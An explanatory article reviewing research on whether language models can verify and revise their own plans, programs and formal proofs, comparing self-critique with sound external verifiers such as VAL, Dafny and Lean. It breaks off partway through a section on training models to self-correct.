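# Can language models check and correct their own plans, code and formalizations?

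## Formal outputs and what it means to check them

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then produce new text piece by piece. Much of what they now write goes to a machine before any person reads it, including plans for robots and software agents, computer programs, and mathematical proofs. These are formal outputs, meaning texts in a language whose rules a machine can apply. The system that produces a formal output is the builder, and the system that judges it is the checker. One model can do both jobs. When a model judges its own output and revises it in response, researchers call this self-critique. Self-critique takes only another prompt, while an outside checker requires someone to write down the rules and build a program that applies them.

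Researchers disagree about how well self-critique works, partly because "checking" means something different for a plan, a program and a theorem.

### A plan

Blocksworld is a toy problem that AI researchers have used for decades. A robot hand moves lettered blocks one at a time until the stacks match a goal. Researchers usually write the problem in PDDL, a language that lists each action with its preconditions (what must hold before the action) and its effects (what changes afterwards). Picking up a block looks like this, where `?b` stands for any block:

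```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (handempty))
               (not (ontable ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a problem in which block a is on b, block d is on c, and the goal is to have c on a. Four actions solve it, and a checker can follow them without any insight by keeping a list of facts, such as which blocks are clear (have nothing on them).

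| Action | Facts the checker looks up | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| unstack d from c | d is on c, d is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds d, c becomes clear |
| put down d | the hand holds d | d is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| pick up c | c is clear, c is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds c |
| stack c on a | the hand holds c, a is clear | c is on a, the hand is empty |

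Each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken, and the goal holds at the end, so the checker accepts the plan. GPT-4, the OpenAI model in the experiment, proposed a different plan: take a off b, put a down, pick up c, and stack c on a. The first two steps work, but the third fails because d is still on c. In the prompt's solved example, the block to build on was also the block in the way, and GPT-4's answer repeats that pattern where it doesn't apply.

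The usual program for checking plans is VAL, which dates from 2004. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses it as an exact validator for Blocksworld plans. When VAL rejects a plan, it can also report which step failed and which precondition was unmet.

### A program

A program has to work for every input, and there may be no end of inputs. Dafny is a programming language in which the author writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, next to the code. Its beginner's guide uses the absolute value of a whole number as an example. In a slightly shortened form:

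```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
{
  y := if x < 0 then -x else x;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires the result y to be zero or more for any number x. Dafny looks for a proof that this holds for every x instead of testing the method on sample numbers. It also proves that the program cannot crash on an error such as a division by zero.

The guide then replaces the body with `y := 0`. The new method returns zero for every input, so it doesn't compute the absolute value, but Dafny accepts it because zero is not negative. Adding a requirement that y equal either x or −x fixes the specification.

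Dafny can also reject correct code. Suppose a programmer keeps the original specification, calls the method on 3 and asserts that the answer is 3. The assertion is true, but Dafny reports an error. When it checks code that calls a method, it uses only the method's specification and ignores the body, which keeps the checking fast. Here the specification guarantees only that the answer is zero or more, which isn't enough to prove that it is 3. According to the guide, a rejection has two main causes: the code and the specification disagree, or the prover failed to find a proof that exists. It can be difficult to tell which is the cause.

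### A theorem

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people write mathematics in a formal language and a machine checks it. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics for Lean, states Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers like this:

```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

For any natural number n, there is a prime p that is at least n. This statement doesn't mention infinity, but it implies that there are infinitely many primes, because a finite list of primes would have a largest member and the theorem always gives a larger one. The proof takes p to be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. If p were smaller than n, it would also divide n!, so it would have to divide 1, which no prime does.

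Lean checks every step of a proof with its kernel, a small core program that does nothing else. Even if elaborate automation found the proof, a bug in that automation won't make Lean accept an invalid one, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

There is more than one correct way to write the theorem down. ZIB's *Infinitude of Primes* (2024), from a mathematics institute in Berlin, gives several versions and proves them equivalent, including that the set of primes is infinite and that every finite set of numbers leaves out some prime. Other variations change the meaning. If the "and" (∧) becomes "or" (∨), the theorem only requires a number that is either at least n or prime. The number n itself meets this condition, so the proof takes one line. The kernel accepts it, but the file no longer states Euclid's theorem.

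### Right by the rules and right as meant

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the stated rules, and complete if it never rejects one that follows them. Stepping through a Blocksworld plan is both sound and complete. Dafny's designers aim for soundness and give up completeness. Some such compromise is unavoidable, because Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behavior. Lean's kernel checks individual proofs, so when it rejects one, the theorem may still be true and another proof may exist.

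A checking procedure can be sound even if the software that implements it has bugs. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) presents a plan validator with a mathematical proof that it works, and shows that existing validators contained errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the repair, in July 2026, of a flaw that let a malicious program get Lean's kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. For high-risk cases, Lean's developers recommend checking a proof with several independently written kernels. They also put unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones, for which ordinary checks are too weak. Such bugs are rare and people fix them when they find them, so "sound" is still a fair, if idealized, description of these tools.

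Even if the software were perfect, a larger limitation would remain. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author intended, and a well-formed statement that is not faithful is a misformalization. The version of Euclid's theorem with "or" in it is a misformalization, and the weak specification of the absolute value has the same defect. A PDDL description can have it too. If the description omits that block d is too heavy for the hand, VAL will pass a plan that fails in the actual room. To judge faithfulness, a checker must compare a formal text with an intention or an English sentence, and there is no set of rules for that comparison.

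### Why people expected checking to be easier

The hope that models can correct their own work through self-critique comes largely from computer science. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a machine can check quickly, however hard they are to find. In graph colouring, a standard example, each point of a network must get one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. With 50 points and three colours, there are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign the colours, and no known method finds a valid colouring quickly for every network. Checking one assignment takes at most 1,225 comparisons, one for each possible link between the 50 points. Planning in general is harder, because even a small problem may require an enormously long plan, but a checker still needs only one pass through the plan.

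*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) rejects the idea that, because checking is so much easier than building, a model that cannot reliably solve a problem might still recognize a wrong answer and try again. The paper finds this assumption behind much of the optimism about self-critique. Problems in NP have a short procedure for checking a solution, but a language model asked whether a colouring is right may not carry out that procedure. If the model does something closer to recalling similar text, the number of steps an algorithm would need has little to do with how often the model is right.

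Their own tests of GPT-4 include the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given only expressions that do equal 24, GPT-4 worked out the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but marked only 79.1% as correct, so on some problems it calculated correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* describes a case in which GPT-4 had instructions for how to check a plan, in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. GPT-4 listed the facts that held at the start, chose the equivalent of picking a block up from the table as its first action, and stated that all the preconditions held, though one was missing from its list. It ended by declaring the plan valid.

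That is one transcript from a 2023 model, and the argument has a gap. A model that writes out long working before it answers can go through the links of a network one by one. If each step is reliable, the model gets the same advantage as the algorithm. We can't determine from complexity theory whether the steps are reliable, so we have to measure it.

Such measurements should account for where the feedback comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for self-critique and revision without feedback from people, tools or other models. It distinguished this from experiments with oracle labels, in which the experimenter uses the known correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Oracle labels are unavailable for open questions. Without them, the techniques the paper examined reduced reasoning accuracy.

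### What a checker adds

How much a checker helps depends on two error rates. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, which equals 1 − T, where T is the share of right outputs that it accepts. Both rates matter, because a checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless.

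Let p be the builder's accuracy without a checker. Of all its outputs, a share pT is right and gets through, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and gets through. The accuracy of the accepted outputs is therefore

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If a builder is right 40% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of right outputs (T = 0.9), then a batch of 1,000 has 400 right outputs, and 360 of them pass. Accuracy among the accepted outputs then depends on F, the share of wrong outputs the checker accepts. If F is 0.2, 120 of the 600 wrong outputs also pass, and accuracy is 360 out of 480, or 75%. If F is 0.8, 480 wrong outputs pass, and accuracy is 360 out of 840, or about 43%, which is barely above the 40% without a checker. If F is 0.9, the same as T, accuracy is 40%.

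The difference between this accuracy and p is the verifier gain. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 37 models as checkers. The gain equals p(1 − p)(T − F) divided by pT + (1 − p)F, so its sign depends only on whether T exceeds F. A sound verifier has an F of zero, so everything it accepts is right, even if it rejects most of the correct outputs. With any other checker, the accuracy of the accepted outputs also depends on how often the builder is right. If the builder is right only 5% of the time and the checker has T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, just 19% of the accepted outputs are right.

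The same checker can also have different values of F, depending on whose mistakes it has to catch and what counts as wrong. A model that checks its own work may repeat the error it made when it produced that work, which raises F towards T. A verifier with an F of zero under the stated rules may have a high F when outputs are judged against what the author meant.

With unlimited attempts, false rejections only slow the process down. The builder tries again until an output passes, and accuracy is the value the formula gives. Real systems limit the number of attempts. Lu and colleagues, for example, allowed ten and kept the last one if none had passed. Suppose the builder with p = 0.4 makes up to ten independent attempts, checked by a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong output. If the verifier accepts 90% of right outputs, the final answer is right about 99% of the time. If it accepts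 only 10% of them, about two-thirds of runs end with nothing accepted, the system falls back on its last attempt, and accuracy drops to about 58%.

Revision can make this much worse, since each attempt builds on criticism of the previous one. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 proposed graph colourings, of which 118 were correct. It rejected 113 of the correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its verdicts were correct 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. When GPT-4 checked and revised its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, the number of graphs it solved fell from 16 out of 100 to 2. Independent attempts with the same error rates would have ended with about 13 solved, so most of the decline must have come from the revisions, which got worse as the rounds went on.

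Researchers have drawn three conclusions about how to check a model's outputs. Some argue that people should rely only on a sound external verifier, because nothing else keeps wrong outputs from getting through. Others argue that training can teach a model to check itself, so that it accepts more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. A third group argues that a separate model should do the checking, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model that produced the output.

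## The view that only a sound external verifier can be relied on

The main advocates of sound verifiers are Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and their colleagues at Arizona State University. In their view, a language model may propose plans and solutions, but a program that applies the rules should decide which ones to accept. They developed this position in 2023 and 2024, largely in reply to papers that reported big gains from self-critique.

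### The optimism of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) uses three prompts to have a single model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The method requires no training and improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from writing dialogue to solving math problems.

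*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) gave the model a signal from outside, such as a message that an attempt had failed. The model then wrote a short note about what had gone wrong, which went into the prompt for the next attempt. On AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over twelve rounds. The gain was 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several articles. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, *Reflexion* solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

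Neither result proves that a model can recognize its own mistakes. In Reflexion, the model received a signal when it failed, and in Self-Refine, the feedback prompt could contain instructions that the first prompt lacked.

### Gains that came from the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* repeated experiments of this kind with and without oracle labels. The labels ensured that revision could correct a wrong answer but never make a right one wrong. Without them, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

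| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with oracle labels | Two rounds, without oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the labels, every gain disappeared. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA), so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. But accuracy fell in all six cases, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, dropped much further on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 36.5%.

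An oracle label can raise accuracy even when the revisions are random guesses. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a program guessed at random among the remaining options each time the oracle reported a mistake, two guesses would correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong first answers on average, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's own revisions, with the same help, reached 89.7%.

Without labels, asking a model to review its answer can lower its accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy dropped from 91.5% to 90.0% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. None of the wordings improved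 its accuracy.

The same paper tested debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in all. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers was more accurate, at 88.2%.

Another cause of some of the reported gains was a weak first prompt. One task in Self-Refine was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt instructed the model to look for missing ones. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When the first prompt clearly stated the requirement, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then reduced this to 75.1%.

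Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found both problems in many other studies. For example, Reflexion produced its feedback on question answering by comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

### GPT-4 and VAL as checkers of plans

Plans are a cleaner test than word problems because VAL can determine whether any given plan is correct. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 on its own. It solved 55 when a second GPT-4 prompt judged each plan and explained any errors, for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL judged the plans instead.

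The paper is often cited for a more striking figure, that GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans, or 84%. That figure covers only the final plan of each run, and a run ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. When GPT-4 rejected a wrong plan, the loop replaced it, and the rejected plan was not counted. Most of the wrong plans that remained were therefore ones GPT-4 had approved, so 84% is not the error rate of a single check.

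Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans once each. It accepted 64 of the 345 wrong plans, a false acceptance rate of 18.6% per check. Even this rate is high for a checker in a loop. If the model proposing plans never finds a correct one for some problem, and the checks are independent, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of 15 wrong plans is 1 − 0.8145¹⁵, or about 95%.

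The 18.6% may also understate the error rate of self-critique, since many of the 345 wrong plans were easy to reject. GPT-4 rejected all 100 plans made of random actions, but it accepted 17 of the 45 wrong plans it had written itself, or 38%. (The paper's breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances instead of 64, so these rates are approximate.) It also accepted 53 of its 55 right plans. With these two rates and a builder that is right 40% of the time, the formula for accepted outputs predicts that 63% of approved plans will be right. In the loop, 54 of the 92 plans GPT-4 approved were right, or 59%.

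For someone who has to use the plans, the number of faulty plans approved matters more than the totals of 55 and 88. GPT-4 approved 38 faulty plans along with 54 good ones, and its approval gave the user no way to tell them apart. VAL approved 88 plans, all of them correct. The other 12 runs ended without an approved plan, so the user knew which problems remained unsolved.

### Four kinds of problem

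Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. They used 100 instances of each and had GPT-4 generate the solutions. They chose Game of 24 puzzles that take people a long time to solve. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names. For example, one action is called "succumb" and has "pain" as a precondition. The sound verifiers were an algebra program for the Game of 24, a short loop that checked each link for graph colouring, and VAL for both versions of Blocksworld.

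The first eight rows of the table give the percentage of problems solved. The last two come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a checker.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, says only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
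| Sound verifier, names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, names every error | n/a | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 25 times | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| GPT-4's false rejection rate (%) | 20.7 | 95.8 | 15.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4's false acceptance rate (%) | 10.4 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 0.5 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains. The drops in the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld were only two and four problems, which could be chance, but the drop in graph colouring was far too large to be chance. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recognized most correct plans, so it usually kept them and tried again on many of the incorrect ones.

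Performance on graph colouring collapsed because GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, so the loop kept revising good ones. GPT-4 did worse still on Mystery Blocksworld, where it approved only five of 500 plans, three of which were correct. Its verdicts there were right 79.6% of the time, but rejecting every plan would have been right 79.4% of the time.

GPT-4's written criticisms often described faults that didn't exist, which a builder following them would then try to repair. In graph colouring, GPT-4 would typically pick two unlinked points of the same colour and claim that they were linked. Of its responses to 100 correct colourings, 98 invented a link or colour. In Blocksworld it often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. It rejected 70 of 100 plans that contained an impossible step, but correctly identified the step and its unmet preconditions in only eight. It did so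 for none of the 40 such plans it had written itself.

The rows for repeated prompts are the strongest evidence that the verifier, not the criticism, produced most of the improvement. GPT-4 answered the same prompt repeatedly, with no feedback or record of its earlier attempts, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. With 15 attempts, this did about as well as the feedback loops in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and it achieved more than half of their gain in the other two domains. The method requires only some variation between attempts and a reliable way to recognize a correct one. Because the prompts stay short, extra attempts take little compute.

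Choosing the most common answer didn't help with graph colouring, although it had worked well on GSM8K, where every correct answer to a word problem is the same number. A graph has many valid colourings, so votes for correct answers are divided among them, and GPT-4 rarely found any of them.

Repeated attempts also help only up to a point. GPT-4 solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems in 15 attempts, but it would have solved nearly all of them if each attempt had a 40% chance of success on every problem. Its successes must have been concentrated on some problems, while on others it hardly ever produced a correct plan for VAL to accept.

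Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback made little difference. Their table supports this in three domains but not in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in Blocksworld, 74% against 86%, on 50 problems. Accurate criticism from a verifier such as VAL can evidently help a model that is already fairly good at the task.

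A result in the paper's appendix counts against the blanket claim that models cannot check themselves. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict, its false acceptance rate in the Game of 24 fell to 0.2% and its false rejection rate to 4.3%. The self-critique loop then solved 32% of the puzzles, up from 3% and close to the 38% solved with a sound verifier, though each check needed 17 times as much output. The same change did little in the other domains, where the loop solved 53% of Blocksworld problems, 5% of Mystery Blocksworld problems and none of the graph problems. GPT-4 could reliably do a line or two of arithmetic, but it still made mistakes when checking a long list of links or preconditions.

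### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct itself, a model has to find the mistake and then write something better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step answers from Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five tasks, people without special training marked the first wrong step, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

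PaLM 2 could often repair a mistake once something else had found it. The researchers then told it which step was wrong, and it rewrote that step and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. When it redid a randomly chosen step instead, it fixed between 5% and 22%.

The repairs also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right. (An answer can be right despite a faulty step.) This matters more when the builder is more accurate. In the object-tracking task, the method fixed 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. At those rates, a builder that starts at 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, one that starts at about 87% would break even, and one that starts at 99% would drop to 92.8%. These figures rest on only 45 right answers per task, but they suggest one reason GPT-4's accuracy fell on GSM8K, where 95.5% of its first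 answers were already right.

The error finder doesn't have to be perfect. In simulations by Tyen and colleagues, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once the finder was right 60% to 70% of the time. They also trained a small model to find errors, which beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%, well below that range. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution for comparison.

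Kamoi and colleagues reach the same diagnosis in their survey: models revise well when they get reliable feedback, and producing that feedback is the hard part. For general tasks, they found no convincing case of a model that improved its answers merely by prompting itself. They did find success under other conditions:

- Reliable feedback is available from outside, for example when a model repairs code after seeing the results of running it.
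- Developers have trained the model to give or use feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.
- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately.

The survey classifies the Game of 24 as easy to check. The experiments with GPT-4 support this only when the model checks step by step.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are outdated, and their error rates are weak evidence about current models. A later planning experiment found a gain from self-critique. The argument about VAL still holds, because VAL never accepts an invalid plan, whichever model wrote it.

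### The LLM-Modulo design

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) base a design on these findings in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They distinguish knowing which actions are possible and what each one does from combining actions so that none undoes another. Language models have absorbed a great deal of the first kind of knowledge from their training text, but the paper argues that when models have to combine actions, they retrieve something similar to plans they have seen.

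The main evidence for this view is that models solve far fewer planning problems when the names in them are disguised. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems when the prompt included one solved example, but only 4.3% of the same problems under misleading names. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, solved 59.3% of the ordinary problems without an example and none of the disguised ones. Changing the names doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. The drop shows that these models relied heavily on familiar wording, but not that every language model must.

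An LLM-Modulo system works as follows:

1. An expert and a language model write a formal description of the domain, for instance in PDDL. The model suggests actions, preconditions and effects, and the expert corrects and approves them. This happens once per domain.
2. The user states the problem and fills any gaps in the request with the model's help. This happens once per problem.
3. The model proposes a plan.
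4. The model converts the plan into the format that each critic requires.
5. The critics examine the plan. Hard critics check correctness, such as preconditions, timing or budget, and may be programs like VAL, simulators or unit tests. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and may be language models themselves.
6. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the process goes back to step 3.

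A critic can report only that the plan is wrong, list some or all of the errors, or suggest a replacement for part of the plan. The controller can pass on one criticism at a time or summarize them all. It can also prompt the model for a very different plan, so that the model doesn't keep producing variations on the same failed plan.

People take no part in steps 3 to 6. This saves their time and avoids the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Similarly, a person who keeps prompting a model until the plan looks right may be doing the planning without realizing it.

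The hard critics make the system sound, but the number of problems it solves depends on how well the model guesses. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of the problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. In Mystery Blocksworld it solved about 10%. GPT-4's poor guesses made the system less useful there, but VAL still accepted no faulty plans.

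Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a planning program can solve a problem, using it can be orders of magnitude cheaper than using a language model. They see their design as valuable for problems that fit a planner's formal language only in part or not at all.

The design also affects training. If a model can't judge its own plans, it shouldn't select its own training examples either, because it would train on its mistakes as though they were correct. Plans that have passed hard critics are safer to train on.

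### Tasks without a sound verifier

The most serious objection to this view is that most real tasks have no sound verifier like VAL. A travel itinerary has to satisfy a budget, opening hours and the traveller's tastes, and no single program can certify all of that. Stechly and colleagues reply that a system can use many partial critics, each checking the plan against the criteria it can assess, and treat agreement among them as verification.

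Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to mission planning at NASA, where different experts and programs examine a plan and each can give only a "no objection" from its own point of view. They tested the approach on a set of travel-planning requests for which the best existing method had a 0.7% success rate with GPT-3.5. They turned the requirements into automatic critics that checked fixed limits, such as the budget, and common sense, such as a varied choice of attractions. With up to ten rounds of criticism, the success rate rose about sixfold, to only about 4%. The experiment shows that partial critics help a weak planner, but leaves open how much they can improve it.

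This reply extends the approach to many more tasks but weakens its guarantee. If every hard critic is sound, an approved itinerary is within budget and visits each museum during its opening hours. But approval doesn't rule out faults that no critic checks for, however many critics there are. If none checks walking distance, the itinerary may still be impossible for the traveler. Adding critics also increases false rejections, unless each is complete within its own area. Five critics that each independently reject 5% of good plans will together accept only about 77% of them.

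Someone also has to write the critics. In the travel experiment, a language model listed the kinds of critics needed, with light human supervision, and could write working code for the budget check and several of the common-sense checks. Language models also help write the domain description in step 1. VAL checks plans against this description but doesn't check the description itself, so the only safeguard against a misformalization there is an expert's review, which happens only once per domain.

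## The view that models can be taught to check themselves

In most experiments where self-critique failed, researchers asked a model whether its answer was right without telling it how to find out. Researchers who think self-critique can work have tried two remedies. One is to instruct the model to follow a checking procedure instead of giving its impression. The other is to train the model with rewards for accurate verdicts or successful corrections. In both cases, they want a system that needs no outside checker when people use it, even if its developers needed one to build it.

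### Instructions that spell out the check

Planning has produced the clearest gains from better instructions. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Their loop runs for up to ten rounds:

1. The model receives the PDDL rules of the domain, 16 solved examples and a new problem, and it writes a plan.
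2. The same model receives the rules, the problem and the plan, and it checks the plan.
3. If the model judges the plan correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and the critique go into the next prompt, and the model writes another plan.

The prompt for step 2 requires the model to find each action's preconditions in the rules, verify that they hold, and write out the resulting state. It forbids skipping any action. At the end, the model must state that the plan is correct, is wrong, or doesn't reach the goal. VAL follows much the same procedure, but here the model does it in writing.

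In one example from the paper, block 5 is on block 2, which is on block 1, which is on block 4, and block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. Gemini's first plan stacks 3 on 2 and 5 on 3, and then calls for picking up 2. The critique rejects this ninth action because 2 has a block on top of it. The second plan calls for lifting 3 while 5 is still on it, and the third calls for picking up 1 from the table, although 1 is on 4. The critiques catch both errors.

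The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with VAL scoring the final plans. In the Mini-Grid domain, a robot crosses rooms and uses keys to reach a position. In the rows with an asterisk, the model made each check five times and took a majority vote.

| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | Validator in the loop | Share of the validator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks* | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 95% |
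| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld* | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 | all |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Gemini did almost as well with self-critique as with the validator. In Mystery Blocksworld it did equally well with both, but solved fewer than two in five problems with either. The misleading names evidently made it hard for Gemini to write a correct plan, even with a perfect checker. On a similar set, self-critique had reduced GPT-4's score to zero.

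Self-critique fell further behind the validator on harder problems. On problems with up to seven blocks, about one in five of the plans it returned was wrong. The validator loop left only about 7% of these problems unsolved, so most of self-critique's other failures must have come from wrong plans that Gemini approved. Bohnet and colleagues found that false acceptances were the most common error and false rejections were very rare. On the hard Mini-Grid problems, the gain of 3.8 points could be due to chance.

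To find out which instructions mattered, the researchers removed them one after another and tested the effect on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks. The removals are cumulative from each row of the table to the next.

| Critique prompt | First plan correct (%) | Final plan correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with eight worked critiques and five votes | 57.1 | 84.6 |
| No votes | 56.2 | 79.7 |
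| No worked critiques | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| No rules of the domain | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| No three-step procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1 | 57.5 |

The last prompt still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason in steps, but it improved accuracy by only 1.4 points. The loop ended after fewer than two rounds on average, although 42.5% of the final plans were wrong, so Gemini must have approved most of those wrong plans almost immediately. A general request to be careful is therefore a poor test of whether a model can check a plan.

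The language of the problem mattered too. When the researchers gave Gemini the critique prompts that Stechly and colleagues had used, with problems in ordinary English, its score rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the problems in PDDL and a request for step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Such differences in wording and format may explain some of the disagreement with the earlier GPT-4 results.

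The model must also be able to follow the procedure. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. But Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model from Google, didn't improve in Blocksworld at all.

Even a capable model can make mistakes that VAL wouldn't. In the paper's example, the last critique lists block 3 as both clear and not clear. It also checks a different plan from the one printed just before it, though this mismatch may be a printing error. The plan it checks reaches the goal, so its verdict is right for that plan.

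### Training a model to revise

The procedure for checking a plan is short enough to write into a prompt. No comparable procedure exists for finding the mistake in a mathematical argument, so researchers working on mathematics have relied more on training.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, is told that there might be an error but not whether there is one, and answers again. Before training, answering again lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.6% to 41.4%.

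An obvious remedy is to show the model examples of successful corrections and train it to imitate them. After such training, accuracy still fell between the two answers, from 55.4% to 41.2%. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right stopped the fall, but mainly because the model now rarely changed anything. The researchers identified two causes:

- The examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model had to correct its own, which were different.
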